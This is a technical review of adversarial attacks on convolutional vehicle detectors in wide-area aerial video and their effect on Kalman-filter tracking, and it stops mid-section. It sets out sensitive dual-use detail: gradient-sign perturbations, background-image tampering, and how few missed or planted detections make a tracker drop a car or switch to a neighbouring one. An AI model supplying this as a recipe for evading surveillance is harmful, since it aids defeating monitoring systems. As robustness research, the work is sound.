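# Adversarial attacks on convolutional vehicle detectors in aerial and wide-area imagery, and their effect on tracking

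## How vehicles are detected and tracked from the air, and how images can be manipulated

Aerial vehicle tracking means automatically finding and following cars and trucks in images from drones, aircraft, balloons or satellites. Traffic engineers use it to measure flows and travel times, and armed forces and border agencies use it for surveillance. Most systems use tracking-by-detection, in which a detector locates every vehicle in each frame and a tracker links those positions into one path per vehicle. The detector is usually a convolutional neural network, whose layers slide small filters across the image. Someone who can change the image, either slightly everywhere or strongly in one spot, can often make the network miss a vehicle or detect one that does not exist. The harm also depends on the tracker, which may continue the vehicle's path despite missed detections, lose the vehicle,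 or switch to following a different one.

A tracker may have little information about each car. In one widely used public video, a car is less than ten pixels wide, each pixel covers about half a metre of ground, and the camera records one frame every 0.8 seconds. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car moves 11 metres, or about twenty pixels, between frames, so its images in consecutive frames do not overlap. The video is also greyscale, and at this size cars look much alike. If the detector misses a car once, the next detection comes 1.6 seconds after the last and about forty pixels further on, and by then a different car may be closer to the predicted position.

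### Drone video, still images and wide-area imagery

Small drones film at ordinary video rates. In their paper on *VETRA*, a dataset of vehicle tracks, Hellekes, Mühlhaus and colleagues list 25 frames a second for one public drone dataset and 30 for another. At 30 frames a second, our 50-kilometre-an-hour car moves about half a metre between frames, so its outlines in consecutive frames overlap and a tracker can link them by the overlap alone. But limits on altitude and control range often confine a drone to one intersection or city block. The VETRA sequences, filmed from airplanes and helicopters, cover up to 9.22 square kilometres each, but at an average of only 1.3 frames a second.

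Still photographs don't show motion, so a detector has to recognise a vehicle by its appearance. DOTA is a large collection of labelled still images taken from aircraft and satellites. *Understanding Dynamic Scenes at Gigapixel Scale* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that 88 per cent of DOTA's second version consists of small crops of 1024×1024 pixels.

Wide-area motion imagery, or WAMI, is airborne video that covers many square kilometres. A cluster of cameras captures it, often from a blimp that stays nearly in place, and software stitches their pictures into one. The video runs at about one frame a second and each vehicle is only a few pixels across, so trackers usually represent a vehicle by its location alone, as Elliethy and Sharma (2017) describe in *Vehicle Tracking in Wide Area Motion Imagery via Stochastic Progressive Association*. Bridges, trees and buildings hide vehicles,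 and imperfect detectors add spurious ones, so trackers for this imagery had to handle missing and false positions long before anyone considered deliberate attacks.

The standard test dataset is WPAFB 2009, which the US Air Force Research Laboratory released and named after Wright-Patterson Air Force Base. Six cameras recorded about 35 square kilometres at 1.25 frames a second. The dataset has 1,025 frames, or a little under fourteen minutes of video, with 512 frames for training and 513 for testing. Annotators marked the vehicles by hand. Each frame measures about 26,000 by 21,000 pixels at full size. The dataset also includes smaller copies, each half the width and height of the one before, so researchers can study the same cars at several sizes.

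### From raw frames to detections

Zhou and Maskell (2019), in *Detecting and Tracking Small Moving Objects in Wide Area Motion Imagery*, built a detector for the version with about 12,000 by 10,000 pixels. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Reliability Validation of Learning Enabled Vehicle Tracking*, combined that detector with a simpler tracker and tested the whole system against adversarial inputs. An attack can enter this system at several points.

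The camera moves, so the software first aligns the earlier frames with the current one. It finds distinctive points, such as corners, in the previous and current frames, matches them, and uses the matches to compute a homography, a 3×3 matrix that maps each point in the previous frame to its position in the current one. A sampling procedure, RANSAC, discards matches that disagree with the rest. Each new frame requires computing only one homography from matches. To align the frame before the previous one, the software multiplies the newest matrix by the one from the previous step. This saves time, but an error in the newest matrix misaligns every earlier frame.

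Next comes background subtraction, which finds moving objects by comparing the current frame with an image of the scene built from earlier, aligned frames. Sun and colleagues use the previous four or five frames. Zhou and Maskell used three for full images and five for smaller areas. At each pixel the background takes the median of the earlier values, so a car that crosses the pixel in one frame out of five leaves no trace. (Sun and colleagues describe a median but print the formula for a mean, in which the passing car would leave a faint ghost.) A car that has stood on the same spot for three of the last five frames, or about 2.4 seconds, becomes part of the background. With $\alpha_t$ for the current frame and $I^{bg}_t$ for the background, a pixel counts as possibly moving when

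$$|I^{bg}_t(x,y)-\alpha_t(x,y)|>\delta_{bc}.$$

Zhou and Maskell set the threshold $\delta_{bc}$ very low, at 8 grey levels for full images and 5 for smaller areas, because later steps cannot recover a faint car that falls below it. A clean-up step then removes specks too small to be vehicles.

The low threshold lets through many false alarms, caused by poor alignment, changes of light, and tall buildings and trees that appear to shift as the camera moves. A classification network filters them out. The software divides the image into cells of 5×5 pixels, and for each cell that contains a candidate it cuts out the surrounding 21×21-pixel window from the current frame and the three frames before it. The network receives these 21×21×4 numbers, 1,764 in all, and returns a score for "moving object"; a score of 0.8 or more passes. Three earlier frames are enough because a moving car usually crosses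 the window in fewer than four frames. Over those frames, a real vehicle appears as empty road followed by an object, a pattern that a badly aligned roof edge does not produce.

Zhou and Maskell trained this network on 500,000 positive and 2,000,000 negative windows from the first 300 frames. They used only places that background subtraction had proposed, to fit the network to that earlier step. As a result, the network has no training on cars too faint for the subtraction to find, and its reliability depends on one setting of the threshold.

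In heavy traffic, several cars merge into one blob, or one car breaks into several. For blobs that lie close together or exceed 20×20 pixels, Sun and colleagues pass a larger window, 45×45 pixels over the same four frames, to a regression network. The network outputs a 15×15 map in which each cell stands for 3×3 pixels of the original. Every local peak above a threshold becomes a vehicle position.

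On the full test video, with no attacker involved, Zhou and Maskell measured a precision of 0.941 and a recall of 0.891. About 6 per cent of the detector's reports were therefore false detections, where there was no vehicle, and about 11 per cent of the real vehicles were missed detections, which the detector did not report. These rates exclude every vehicle that moved less than 0.8 metres between two frames, which is walking pace or slower. This rule removes some 60 per cent of the labels, leaving about 900 of the roughly 2,230 marked vehicles in an average test frame. An attack has to be judged against a detector that already misses about 11 per cent of moving vehicles and does not detect parked ones.

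### From detections to tracks

Sun and colleagues follow one vehicle at a time with a Kalman filter, an algorithm that predicts the vehicle's position and velocity and corrects the prediction with each new detection. The filter keeps a state $s_t=(x,y,v_x,v_y)^\top$, where $x$ and $y$ are the position in pixels and $v_x$ and $v_y$ the velocity in pixels per frame. It also keeps a covariance matrix $P_t$, which expresses how uncertain that state is. Between frames it predicts:

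$$s_{t|t-1}=F\,s_{t-1},\qquad P_{t|t-1}=F\,P_{t-1}F^\top+Q.$$

The matrix $F$ adds the velocity to the position and leaves the velocity as it was, which amounts to driving straight on at constant speed. The matrix $Q$ adds uncertainty for whatever the driver does differently. Sun and colleagues suggest a noise constant of $\sigma_q=3$ for it. When a detection $z_t$ arrives, the standard correction is

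$$y_t=z_t-H\,s_{t|t-1},\qquad S_t=H\,P_{t|t-1}H^\top+R,\qquad K_t=P_{t|t-1}H^\top S_t^{-1},$$

$$s_t=s_{t|t-1}+K_t\,y_t,\qquad P_t=(I-K_tH)\,P_{t|t-1}.$$

Here $H$ extracts the position from the state, and $y_t$ is the gap between the detected and predicted positions. $R$ is the detector's expected error, for which Sun and colleagues suggest a standard deviation of 5 pixels. $S_t$ is the expected spread of the gap, the gain $K_t$ sets how much of the gap goes into the new state, and $I$ is the identity matrix.

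A frame holds hundreds of detections, so the tracker must choose one. It takes the detection nearest to the predicted position and accepts it only if it lies within the gate, the region around the prediction within which a detection may be assigned to the track:

$$D_t=\sqrt{y_t^\top S_t^{-1}\,y_t}\le 2.$$

$D_t$, the Mahalanobis distance, measures the gap in units of its expected spread. For example, if an operator starts the track by hand with an uncertainty of 30 pixels in position and 20 pixels per frame in velocity, the gate has a radius of about 73 pixels in the next frame. After a run of regular detections, the same equations, with one frame as the unit of time, settle at a radius of about 17 pixels, or nine metres. The gain is then about 0.67 for position and 0.35 for velocity, so a detection ten pixels from the prediction shifts the estimated position by nearly seven pixels and the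 estimated velocity by three and a half pixels per frame.

The rule chooses the nearest detection inside the gate by position alone, without checking whether it belongs to the right car. If no detection falls inside the gate, the filter skips the correction, its uncertainty accumulates and the gate widens, until the covariance passes a fixed limit and the tracker drops the track. The next section shows how to calculate how fast the errors grow.

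Zhou and Maskell used a different type of tracker, a Gaussian mixture probability hypothesis density filter, which follows all vehicles at once and gives each possible track a weight. Even without interference, it split the average vehicle's path into 1.46 to 2.46 separate tracks across six test areas. It less often mixed different vehicles in one track; on average, 89 to 94 per cent of a track belonged to its main vehicle.

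### Appearance, motion and newer detectors

Most object detectors outside WAMI find objects by their appearance in a single image. The YOLO family ("You Only Look Once") is the usual example. Ye and Kyrkou (2026), in *A Review of Vision-based Vehicle Detection for UAV-based Traffic Monitoring*, contrast such one-stage detectors, which produce boxes and class probabilities in a single pass, with two-stage designs such as Faster R-CNN, which propose regions and then refine them. In classic YOLO versions, each box also has an objectness score, the detector's confidence from 0 to 1 that the box contains an object, and the system drops boxes that score below a threshold. Single-image detectors use no alignment or background image, and they find parked cars as easily as moving ones. Their networks take in every pixel of the image, whereas in the Zhou and Maskell chain most of the image never reaches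 a network.

This approach fails on tiny vehicles. In *Exploiting Temporal Context for Tiny Object Detection*, Corsel, van Lier and colleagues (2023) measured where it fails by running a large YOLOv5 network on one area of WPAFB 2009 at four resolutions. They then gave a modified version of the network three consecutive frames and the differences between them. The scores below are F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, in per cent.

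| Size of vehicle box (pixels) | One frame | Three frames and their differences |
|---|---|---|
| 30×30 | 89.6 | 95.5 |
| 15×15 | 85.7 | 94.0 |
| 8×8 | 65.9 | 92.1 |
| 4×4 | 49.0 | 85.0 |

Appearance alone is a weaker guide at every size, but it remains usable down to about fifteen pixels. Below that it fails, while motion still separates a car from the road. The camera is part of the problem. In *Appearance and Motion Based Persistent Multiple Object Tracking*, Sommer, Krüger and Teutsch mounted a 150-megapixel colour camera under a helicopter at 2,200 metres. It produced wide-area images at about 26 centimetres a pixel, and an appearance-based network did find vehicles in them. Preliminary results on satellite video, from Velychko, Singh and colleagues in *Image Preprocessing and YOLO Architectures for Enhanced Small and Slow-Moving Object Detection*, also suggest that the camera matters.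 Adding motion masks to a YOLOv10 network raised F1 on grey frames from 0.151 to 0.389. On colour frames, a plain YOLOv5 reached 0.475 and the version with masks 0.465, so the masks brought no advantage over the best plain network.

Detectors that rely on motion lose a car when it stops at a traffic light. Newer designs therefore drop the separate subtraction step and give a network several frames directly. *ClusterNet* (LaLonde, 2018), a two-stage network that predates Zhou and Maskell's work, took this approach and was the first in WAMI to detect completely stationary objects. *HM-Net* (Motorcu, Ates and colleagues, 2021) is a one-stage network that takes the current frame, the previous frame and its own previous map of detections, with a reported F1 of 96.2 per cent on WPAFB 2009. Because the network reuses this map, clusters of false detections tend to persist and grow from frame to frame,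 and Motorcu and colleagues had to add filters and special training data to limit them. A false detection planted by an attacker would be fed back into the network in the same way.

For moving vehicles, the gain over the 2019 chain is modest. Zhou and Maskell scored 0.947 on roughly the same area and resolution where Corsel and colleagues later scored 0.940. The newer networks are better mainly in other respects, such as detecting stationary or even smaller vehicles and, in HM-Net's case, speed. Some also add a delay. *Spatiotemporal Object Detection for Improved Aerial Vehicle Detection in Traffic Monitoring* (2024) points out that the input Corsel and colleagues chose includes the frame after the current one. At WAMI frame rates, waiting for that frame delays every detection by at least 0.8 seconds.

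Work from 2024 to 2026 relies more on general-purpose detectors, helped by sharper images. Hellekes and colleagues cut each large frame into overlapping tiles of 1024×1024 pixels and ran them through DINO, a detector that uses transformer layers to relate distant parts of a picture. It reached an average precision of about 97 per cent for light vehicles, but each pixel in their imagery covers at most 20 centimetres, so a car is over twenty pixels long. Zhu and colleagues also used tiles, testing twenty standard detectors on images from a drone camera that takes a 122-megapixel frame every two seconds. Almost all their labelled objects fill at least 0.001 per cent of the frame, or about 1,200 pixels, compared with fewer than 100 for a car in the images Zhou and Maskell used.

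Delay is the main limitation at this scale. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, a small YOLOv8 network took 4.87 seconds per frame and Faster R-CNN took 14.39 seconds, so their results arrive at least three and eight frames late, respectively. Motion detection is still useful where the area is large and the vehicles are small. Hensoldt and Fraunhofer IOSB's *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) describes a camp-protection scenario in which a WAMI sensor detects moving objects and sorts them coarsely, for instance into a fast vehicle or a group of people, and steerable cameras then take close-ups.

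This shift changes what an attacker has to do. Attack methods developed for ordinary photographs work almost unchanged against a tiled single-frame detector. An attack on the 2019 chain has to work on a four-frame window and also get past, or exploit, the subtraction step.

### Perturbations, patches and what the attacker knows

An adversarial perturbation is a change to the input image chosen to make a network give a wrong output. If $x$ is the original image as a list of pixel values and $\delta$ is the change, the network receives $x'=x+\delta$. The attacker may want a missed detection, which leaves a real vehicle out of the detector's output, or a false detection, which gives the tracker a nonexistent vehicle to follow.

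With no limit on $\delta$ the task is trivial, since anyone can paint the whole picture black. Researchers therefore bound its size by a number $\epsilon$, commonly in one of two ways:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|\le\epsilon\qquad\text{or}\qquad\|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_i\delta_i^2}\le\epsilon.$$

The L-infinity norm on the left limits how much any single pixel can change, but lets every pixel change by that much. The L2 norm on the right limits the total change, which the attacker can spread thinly or concentrate in one place. The classification network takes 1,764 input values on a scale from 0 to 255. If every value changes by 8 grey levels, the most that an L-infinity limit of 8 allows, the L2 size is $8\times\sqrt{1764}=336$. An L2 limit of 336 would also allow one pixel to change from black to white, which has an L2 size of 255. A value of $\epsilon$ therefore means little without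 the norm and the pixel scale. The L-infinity limit of 8 also equals the subtraction threshold that Zhou and Maskell used on full images, so on plain road a slightly larger change to the current frame could create new candidates by itself.

To find an effective $\delta$, the attacker can use the calculation that trains the network. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce a loss $J$, a number that is high when the output is wrong. The gradient-step attack leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image to raise the loss:

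$$x'=x+\epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y)\big).$$

Here $\theta$ is the weights and $y$ is the correct answer, for example "vehicle". The gradient $\nabla_x J$ gives the strength and direction of each pixel's effect on the loss, and the sign function keeps only the direction. Each pixel value then changes by exactly $\epsilon$ in the direction that increases the loss. Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy introduced this step in 2014 as the fast gradient sign method. To make the detector report a vehicle where there is none, the attacker sets $y$ to "vehicle" at an empty spot and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

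Such small changes work because their effects add up. A convolutional layer computes weighted sums of its inputs, and the usual activation function between layers keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero. Close to any given image, the whole network therefore behaves almost like one large weighted sum. Suppose all 1,764 inputs affect the loss equally strongly, by an amount $g$ per grey level. Random noise of size $\epsilon$ raises some inputs and lowers others, so most of its effect on the loss cancels, and the typical total is $\epsilon g\sqrt{1764}=42\,\epsilon g$. The gradient step chooses the direction of each change so that all the effects add, which gives $1764\,\epsilon g$, or 42 times as much. This is why a detector can tolerate camera noise and still fail under a deliberately computed change of the same size. The linear approximation becomes inaccurate for larger changes,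 so stronger attacks take many small steps, recompute the gradient after each one and stay within the limit.

The WAMI chain complicates the calculation. A yes-or-no threshold has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so the classification network's gradient does not indicate whether the altered pixels will still pass background subtraction. An altered frame is also used more than once. It serves first as the current frame, then as history for the classification network in the next three steps and as part of the background in the next four or five, so one change can have effects that the attacker did not compute.

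Perturbations of this kind require access to the image data somewhere between the camera and the network, and Sun and colleagues assume an adversary with a limited ability to intercept those inputs. An adversarial patch needs no such access because it is confined to one visible area and can be printed and placed in the scene. The size of that area is limited, but the pixel values within it are not bounded by $\epsilon$. The pattern has to remain effective after printing, in changing light, from different viewing angles and when blurred by distance. Resolution strictly limits the detail it can contain. At half a metre per pixel, a car roof fills only around ten pixels, which leaves little room for a pattern, whereas in video from a low-flying drone the same roof may fill thousands.

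Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the target network. A white-box attack is computed with full knowledge of that network, including its weights, as the gradient formula requires. Zhou and Maskell published their trained network, so researchers can run white-box tests on it, but the operator of a working surveillance system has good reason to keep its network secret. An outsider must then use a transfer attack, which is computed on one network and used on another in the hope that both respond to similar patterns. White-box results show how severe an attack can be, but transfer results are usually the better guide to what an outsider could do.

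A filter that smooths the image before detection may stop an attack whose author did not expect it. A defence-aware attack is computed with knowledge of the defence, for instance by including the smoothing in the gradient calculation, so that the perturbation survives it. A defence tested only against other attacks may score well because those attacks were not designed to overcome it.

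## What the tracker's equations predict when detections are missed or invented

Sun and colleagues published their Kalman filter's settings, so we can calculate how far a missed or false detection moves a track off course. Unless a source is named, the numbers below come from those calculations, not from tests on video. They assume a car driving straight at constant speed, a tracker that follows only that car, and pixels half a metre wide.

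### Which errors can reach the tracker

The classification network runs only on the places where background subtraction has found a change, and its output for each is yes or no. *Formal Verification of Robustness and Resilience of Learning-Enabled State Estimation Systems* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) argues that the errors that can affect the track are therefore "discrete and finite". The tracker takes the nearest detection inside its gate. If there are four, an attacker who can only erase detections can make it take one of the other three, or none, so the frame has five possible outcomes and a program can list them all. To make the tracker take the third nearest, the attacker has to erase the two nearer ones, and the sizes of those two image changes add up.

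The argument depends on what the attacker can do. Huang and colleagues consider only attacks that change a classification from "vehicle" to "no vehicle", and leave out detections in slightly wrong positions. Someone who alters the frame before subtraction can also create new candidates on empty road. Disturbing the alignment of the frames is worse, because the tracker uses the same alignment to correct its predicted position for camera motion. The alignment error can take any value, so no program can list all the outcomes.

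### An altered frame in the background image

An attacker can also change the background that the software compares with the current frame. Whether one altered frame can then hide part of a car depends on whether the software computes the background as a median or a mean. Sun and colleagues describe a median but print the formula for a mean, and Huang and colleagues repeat both the description and the formula.

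Take a road with a grey level of 90, a car with a grey level of 120, a subtraction threshold of 20 and four stored frames. The attacker raises one pixel of one stored frame to 130. The mean at that pixel becomes (90 + 90 + 90 + 130) / 4 = 100. When the car arrives there, the difference is exactly 20, which does not exceed the threshold, so the subtraction overlooks the pixel. The median is still 90 and the difference 30, so a system that uses the median finds it. The same example with more altered frames gives these background values:

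| Stored frames | Frames altered | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 100, car pixel hidden | 90, found |
| 4 | 2 | 110, hidden | 110, hidden |
| 5 | 1 | 98, found | 90, found |
| 5 | 2 | 106, hidden | 90, found |
| 5 | 3 | 114, hidden | 130, hidden |

With four frames, the median is the average of the two middle values, so altering two frames is enough to move it, while with five frames it takes three. The same limit applies to ordinary traffic. In *Deep Neural Network Concepts for Background Subtraction*, Bouwmans, Javed and colleagues (2018) identify the main challenge as the case where more than half of the frames used to build the background contain moving objects.

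The working system probably uses the median. Zhou and Maskell, who built the detector, describe a median and give no formula for a mean. Their threshold for smaller areas, 5 grey levels with five stored frames, also makes little sense with a mean. A passing car 30 levels brighter than the road would raise a five-frame mean by 6 levels, so the subtraction would produce a false change at every spot the car had crossed, for five frames afterwards.

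Low thresholds also mean that hiding a car this way takes a larger change to the image. At the threshold of 8 grey levels that Zhou and Maskell used for full images, the attacker in the four-frame example would have to raise the stored pixel to 178 instead of 130, even if the background is a mean. To hide a whole car, the attacker has to alter enough pixels for the clean-up step to discard the rest, and has to do so on a stretch of road that the car has not yet reached. The altered patch of road also counts as a change in its own frame, where the network may report it as a vehicle.

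An altered frame is used to compute the background for another 3.2 to 4 seconds and stays in the classification network's input for another 2.4 seconds. Because the background is a median, the altered frame has little effect on it if most of the other stored frames are clean. The network lacks this protection because it takes each stored frame directly as input.

The published experiments closest to an attack on this step involve networks that compare two images of the same land and label what changed. Yu, Xu and Ghamisi (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection*, attacked six such networks on four datasets. They had full knowledge of each network and changed no pixel value by more than 2 grey levels out of 255. When they altered only the earlier image, the score for the later date fell by 30 to 59 per cent, depending on the network. When they altered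 only the later image, the score for the earlier date fell by 25 to 58 per cent. Attacks computed on one network and used on another were considerably weaker.

These networks label land cover, such as buildings or crops, and learn from examples how to compare images, whereas the WAMI chain subtracts one image from another with a fixed rule. The results are therefore weak evidence about the subtraction. They are more relevant to the classification network, which also takes frames from several times at once, and they suggest that an altered frame could still cause errors after it has moved into that network's history. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Camera-based 3D Object Detection* (2023) found a limit to this effect in BEVFormer, a network for road scenes that carries information over from earlier frames. Clean earlier frames weakened an attack on a single frame, but when the attack continued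 through every frame, errors accumulated in the stored information.

### How the gate grows when detections are missing

The filter treats the horizontal and vertical directions alike, so the calculation needs only one of them. The predicted variances of position and velocity are $p$ and $v$, and their predicted covariance is $c$. The expected variance of the difference between the detected and predicted positions is then $S=p+\sigma_r^2=p+25$.

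Each correction lowers the velocity variance by $c^2/S$, and each prediction adds $\sigma_q^2=9$ for whatever the driver may do. After a run of regular detections these two amounts balance, which gives $c=3\sqrt{S}$. The position variance and the covariance must also return to the same values in every frame. Together the three conditions leave one equation for $r=\sqrt{S}$:

$$r^2-3r-48.5-\frac{75}{r}+\frac{625}{r^2}=0.$$

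Since $S$ must be larger than 25, the only valid solution is $r\approx 8.65$. The gate extends to two standard deviations, so its steady radius is $2r\approx 17.3$ pixels.

When a detection is missing, the filter predicts without correcting. At $n$ frames after the last accepted detection, the variance of the gap is

$$S(n)=25+16.64+17.35\,n+12.76\,n^2+3\,n^3.$$

The 25 is the detector's assumed error, and 16.64 is the uncertainty of the position just after the last correction. The terms in $n$ and $n^2$ come from the uncertain velocity, which matters more the longer the filter extrapolates. The term in $n^3$ accounts for the driver's freedom to speed up, brake or turn. In the frame after a detection $n=1$, and $n$ increases by one with every miss. The gate radius $2\sqrt{S(n)}$ is therefore 17.3 pixels (about 9 metres) with no misses, 24.6 pixels (12 metres) after one, 34.0 pixels (17 metres)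 after two and 45.0 pixels (23 metres) after three. After three misses, the gate's area is nearly seven times its area with no misses.

These radii do not depend much on which covariance is used or on the assumed detector error. Sun and colleagues describe $S$ in their text, but their gate formula uses the predicted covariance $P$. With the position part of $P$, the radii would be 14.1, 22.5, 32.5 and 43.9 pixels. If the filter assumed a detector error of 3 pixels instead of 5, they would be about 12, 19, 29 and 40. The gate grows mainly because the velocity is uncertain and the driver is free to maneuver, so a more accurate detector would not prevent the growth.

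A few misses do little harm to the track of a car driving in a straight line at constant speed, because the prediction moves with the car and the next detection falls near the centre of a larger gate. Moderate braking makes little difference. A car that starts to brake at 3 metres per second squared just after the last detection is about 17 pixels behind the prediction after two misses, inside a gate of 34 pixels. Corners cause larger errors. A car that takes a right-angled corner with a radius of eight metres at 25 kilometres an hour is about 30 pixels from the prediction after two misses, and after three it has reached the edge of the gate. Even while it is still inside the gate, any other vehicle closer to the predicted straight line takes precedence over it.

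The gate also causes misses by rejecting correct detections. If the filter's assumptions hold exactly, a gate of two standard deviations in two dimensions accepts $1-e^{-2}$, or 86 per cent, of correct detections. The tracker skips the correction for the other 14 per cent, just as if the detector had missed the car. The true share rejected is probably lower, because 5 pixels is a generous error for a car less than ten pixels long. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) used a 99 per cent gate for a road tracker. In the WAMI filter, that gate would have a steady radius of 26 pixels, growing to 52 after two misses, so the tracker would reject fewer correct detections but accept more wrong ones.

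The tracker drops a track when the trace, the sum of the variances of the two position and two velocity components, exceeds a limit that Sun and colleagues do not give. A new track starts with a trace of 2,600, so the limit must be higher than that, or the tracker would drop every track immediately. A settled track exceeds 2,600 only after six misses in a row, when the gate has a radius of 85 pixels, or 43 metres. In a city, a circle of that size will often contain several other vehicles.

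### What one false detection does

A false detection changes the estimated position and velocity only if the detector misses the real car in the same frame or the real car is further from the predicted position than the false detection is. In the examples that follow, the real car is exactly where the filter predicts, and the detector misses it in the frame with the false detection.

Suppose there were no earlier misses and the false detection lies 15 pixels from the prediction. At the steady gains, the estimated position moves by 10.0 pixels and the estimated velocity by 5.2 pixels per frame. Both errors carry into the next prediction, which is off by 15.2 pixels. The gate still has a radius of 17.3 pixels, so the real car is just inside it. If the detector finds the car again and nothing else is closer, the prediction error falls to 5.0 pixels in the following frame and 0.1 in the next.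 The error then reaches about 2 pixels in the opposite direction before it dies out.

Now suppose the detector has missed the car twice and the false detection in the third frame lies 30 pixels from the predicted position. The gate has grown to 34 pixels, so the tracker accepts it. Because the prediction has become more uncertain, the filter gives the new detection more weight, with a position gain of 0.914 and a velocity gain of 0.302. The next prediction is off by $30\times(0.914+0.302)=36.5$ pixels, and the gate shrinks back to 17.8 pixels. The real car is now about twice that distance from the prediction, so the tracker ignores it even if the detector works perfectly from then on.

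The formula for the new covariance does not contain the detection $z_t$, so any accepted detection shrinks the gate by the same amount, whether or not it came from the right car. As Bar-Shalom and Tse (1975) described, a standard filter that uses the nearest detection ignores the chance that the detection came from something else, so it underestimates the error in its estimates and may lose the track.

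The same calculation gives the distance beyond which a false detection makes the tracker lose the car, for each number of earlier misses. The last column shows how much of the gate's area lies beyond that distance.

| Misses before the false detection | Gate radius (pixels) | Distance beyond which the car is lost (pixels) | Share of the gate where a false detection loses the car |
|---|---|---|---|
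| 0 | 17.3 | 17.1 | 2% |
| 1 | 24.6 | 15.1 | 63% |
| 2 | 34.0 | 14.6 | 81% |
| 3 | 45.0 | 14.7 | 89% |

The distance in the third column increases most with the first miss. It hardly changes after that, because the next gate always shrinks back to nearly 18 pixels, but the area in which the tracker accepts detections keeps growing. As Huang and colleagues point out, the gate limits the error at each step, however powerful the attacker, but that limit rises when detections are missed. The largest possible shift of the estimated position in one frame is 11.5 pixels with no earlier misses and 43 pixels after three.

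The tracker may still recover a lost car through the same growth of the gate. In the 30-pixel example, suppose the false detection was a single phantom and the road is otherwise empty. The tracker finds nothing near its wrong prediction and keeps extrapolating, so the prediction drifts another 9 pixels from the real car each frame. The gate grows slowly at first and then faster than the drift. In the eighth frame after the false detection, or 6.4 seconds later, the prediction is 100 pixels off but the gate's radius is 101 pixels, so the gate includes the real car again. By then the trace of the covariance has passed 5,000, so the tracker recovers the car only if its limit for dropping a track is higher than that.

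The size of the gap between detection and prediction is a poor indicator that the tracker has chosen the wrong detection. The gate rejects the largest gaps, so the accepted ones have only 69 per cent of the variance $S$ that the filter predicts in two dimensions, even in normal operation. *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (2025) derives this effect exactly and proves that choosing the smallest of several gaps shrinks them further. A track that has moved over to a neighbouring car can therefore show smaller gaps than normal. The growth of the covariance during a run of misses is easier to notice, and some defences use it to trigger an alarm.

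### Why consecutive misses in traffic are dangerous

A phantom detection has to appear in the right place at the right time to mislead the tracker, whereas another vehicle supplies real detections in every frame. If the tracker mistakenly chooses the other vehicle's detection, what happens next depends on how that vehicle moves.

Mistaking an oncoming car for the target disrupts the track least. If each car is travelling at 50 kilometres an hour, they move apart by more than forty pixels per frame, so the wrong one has left the gate by the next frame. Even a false detection at the edge of the steady gate changes the estimated velocity by only 6 pixels per frame, while the true speed is about 22, so the prediction keeps moving in roughly the right direction and the real car is usually still in the gate. Huang and colleagues give much the same explanation for a test in which the track jumped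 to the opposite lane and returned.

A car travelling alongside at the same speed is much more likely to take over the track. If lanes are 3.5 metres wide, it is 7 pixels away and always inside the gate. If the detector misses the tracked car once, the tracker takes the neighbour's detection instead, and its next prediction is 7.1 pixels from the tracked car, almost exactly where the neighbour now is. The tracked car is still inside the gate, but the neighbour is nearer to the prediction, so the tracker stays with the wrong car. Errors of a few pixels in the detected positions could make the tracker switch back, so in practice the track might also alternate between the two cars.

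For cars in the same lane, the result depends on their spacing. In slow traffic, with front bumpers 12 metres apart, the car behind is 24 pixels away. It falls inside the gate after one miss, so a second miss in a row lets the tracker match the wrong car to the track. The original car then lies outside the next gate. At 50 kilometres an hour, with a car following 1.5 seconds behind, the distance is 42 pixels, and the same mistake takes four misses in a row.

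Studies of road video agree that a tracker tolerates brief errors. *Weighted Average Precision* (2020) concluded that, with a Kalman tracker, only attacks that succeed over several frames deceive an autonomous vehicle's whole perception system. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) found that placing a false box slightly to one side of the real vehicle takes far fewer frames than erasing the vehicle, because it also corrupts the tracker's velocity estimate. But three missed frames last only a tenth of a second in video at 30 frames a second, compared with 2.4 seconds in WAMI.

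Runs of misses also occur without an attacker. If the detector missed 11 per cent of moving vehicles at random, about one vehicle in 84 would be in its second consecutive miss at any moment. But real misses are not random. Zhou and Maskell found that the main cause was background subtraction failing on slow vehicles that looked similar to the road, and such vehicles tend to stay hard to detect for several frames. Slow traffic is also dense, so the cars most likely to disappear for two or three frames are often the ones with another car close by. An attacker may therefore only need to extend an existing gap by erasing one or two more detections.

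All these results describe a filter that tracks only one vehicle. A tracker that follows every vehicle could assign a neighbour's detection to the neighbour's own track, but it may fail differently, as the published settings of Zhou and Maskell's multi-vehicle filter show. That filter assumes that a vehicle remains in the scene with probability 0.95 and that the detector finds it with probability 0.8. In the standard form of this filter, each miss multiplies a track's weight by $0.95\times(1-0.8)=0.19$. After one miss, a track with a weight of 1 falls to 0.19, below the 0.5 at which the filter reports a vehicle. After two, it falls to 0.036, below the 0.05 at which the filter deletes the track. The filter would therefore end the path after two misses and start a new one when the car reappeared, whereas the single Kalman filter would continue the same path and perhaps start following another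 car.

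## Attacks on stored aerial images

The easiest way to test an attack on a detector is to alter existing images. A program changes some of the pixels, runs the detector on the altered image and compares the output with its output on the original. Researchers can test many detectors on thousands of images this way because they do not have to print a pattern or fly a camera. These tests give the attacker an unrealistic advantage, because every pixel value reaches the network exactly as computed.

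Most studies of this kind score detectors by average precision (AP). Lowering a detector's confidence threshold finds more objects but also produces more false detections. AP summarises this trade-off by combining the precision at every level of recall into one number between 0 and 1, or 0 and 100 per cent. Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of AP over the object classes. A tracker receives detections at a single threshold, so AP can fall without reducing the number of detections the tracker receives.

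### Faint noise over the whole image

*Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type* (van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf, 2024) measures how one faint noise pattern affects the detection of vehicles at different distances. The cameras filmed the vehicles from the side, not from the air, at ranges from 1,000 to 4,500 metres. Nine vehicles, including a pickup truck and a battle tank, each drove in a circle 100 metres across, so the videos show all sides of them.

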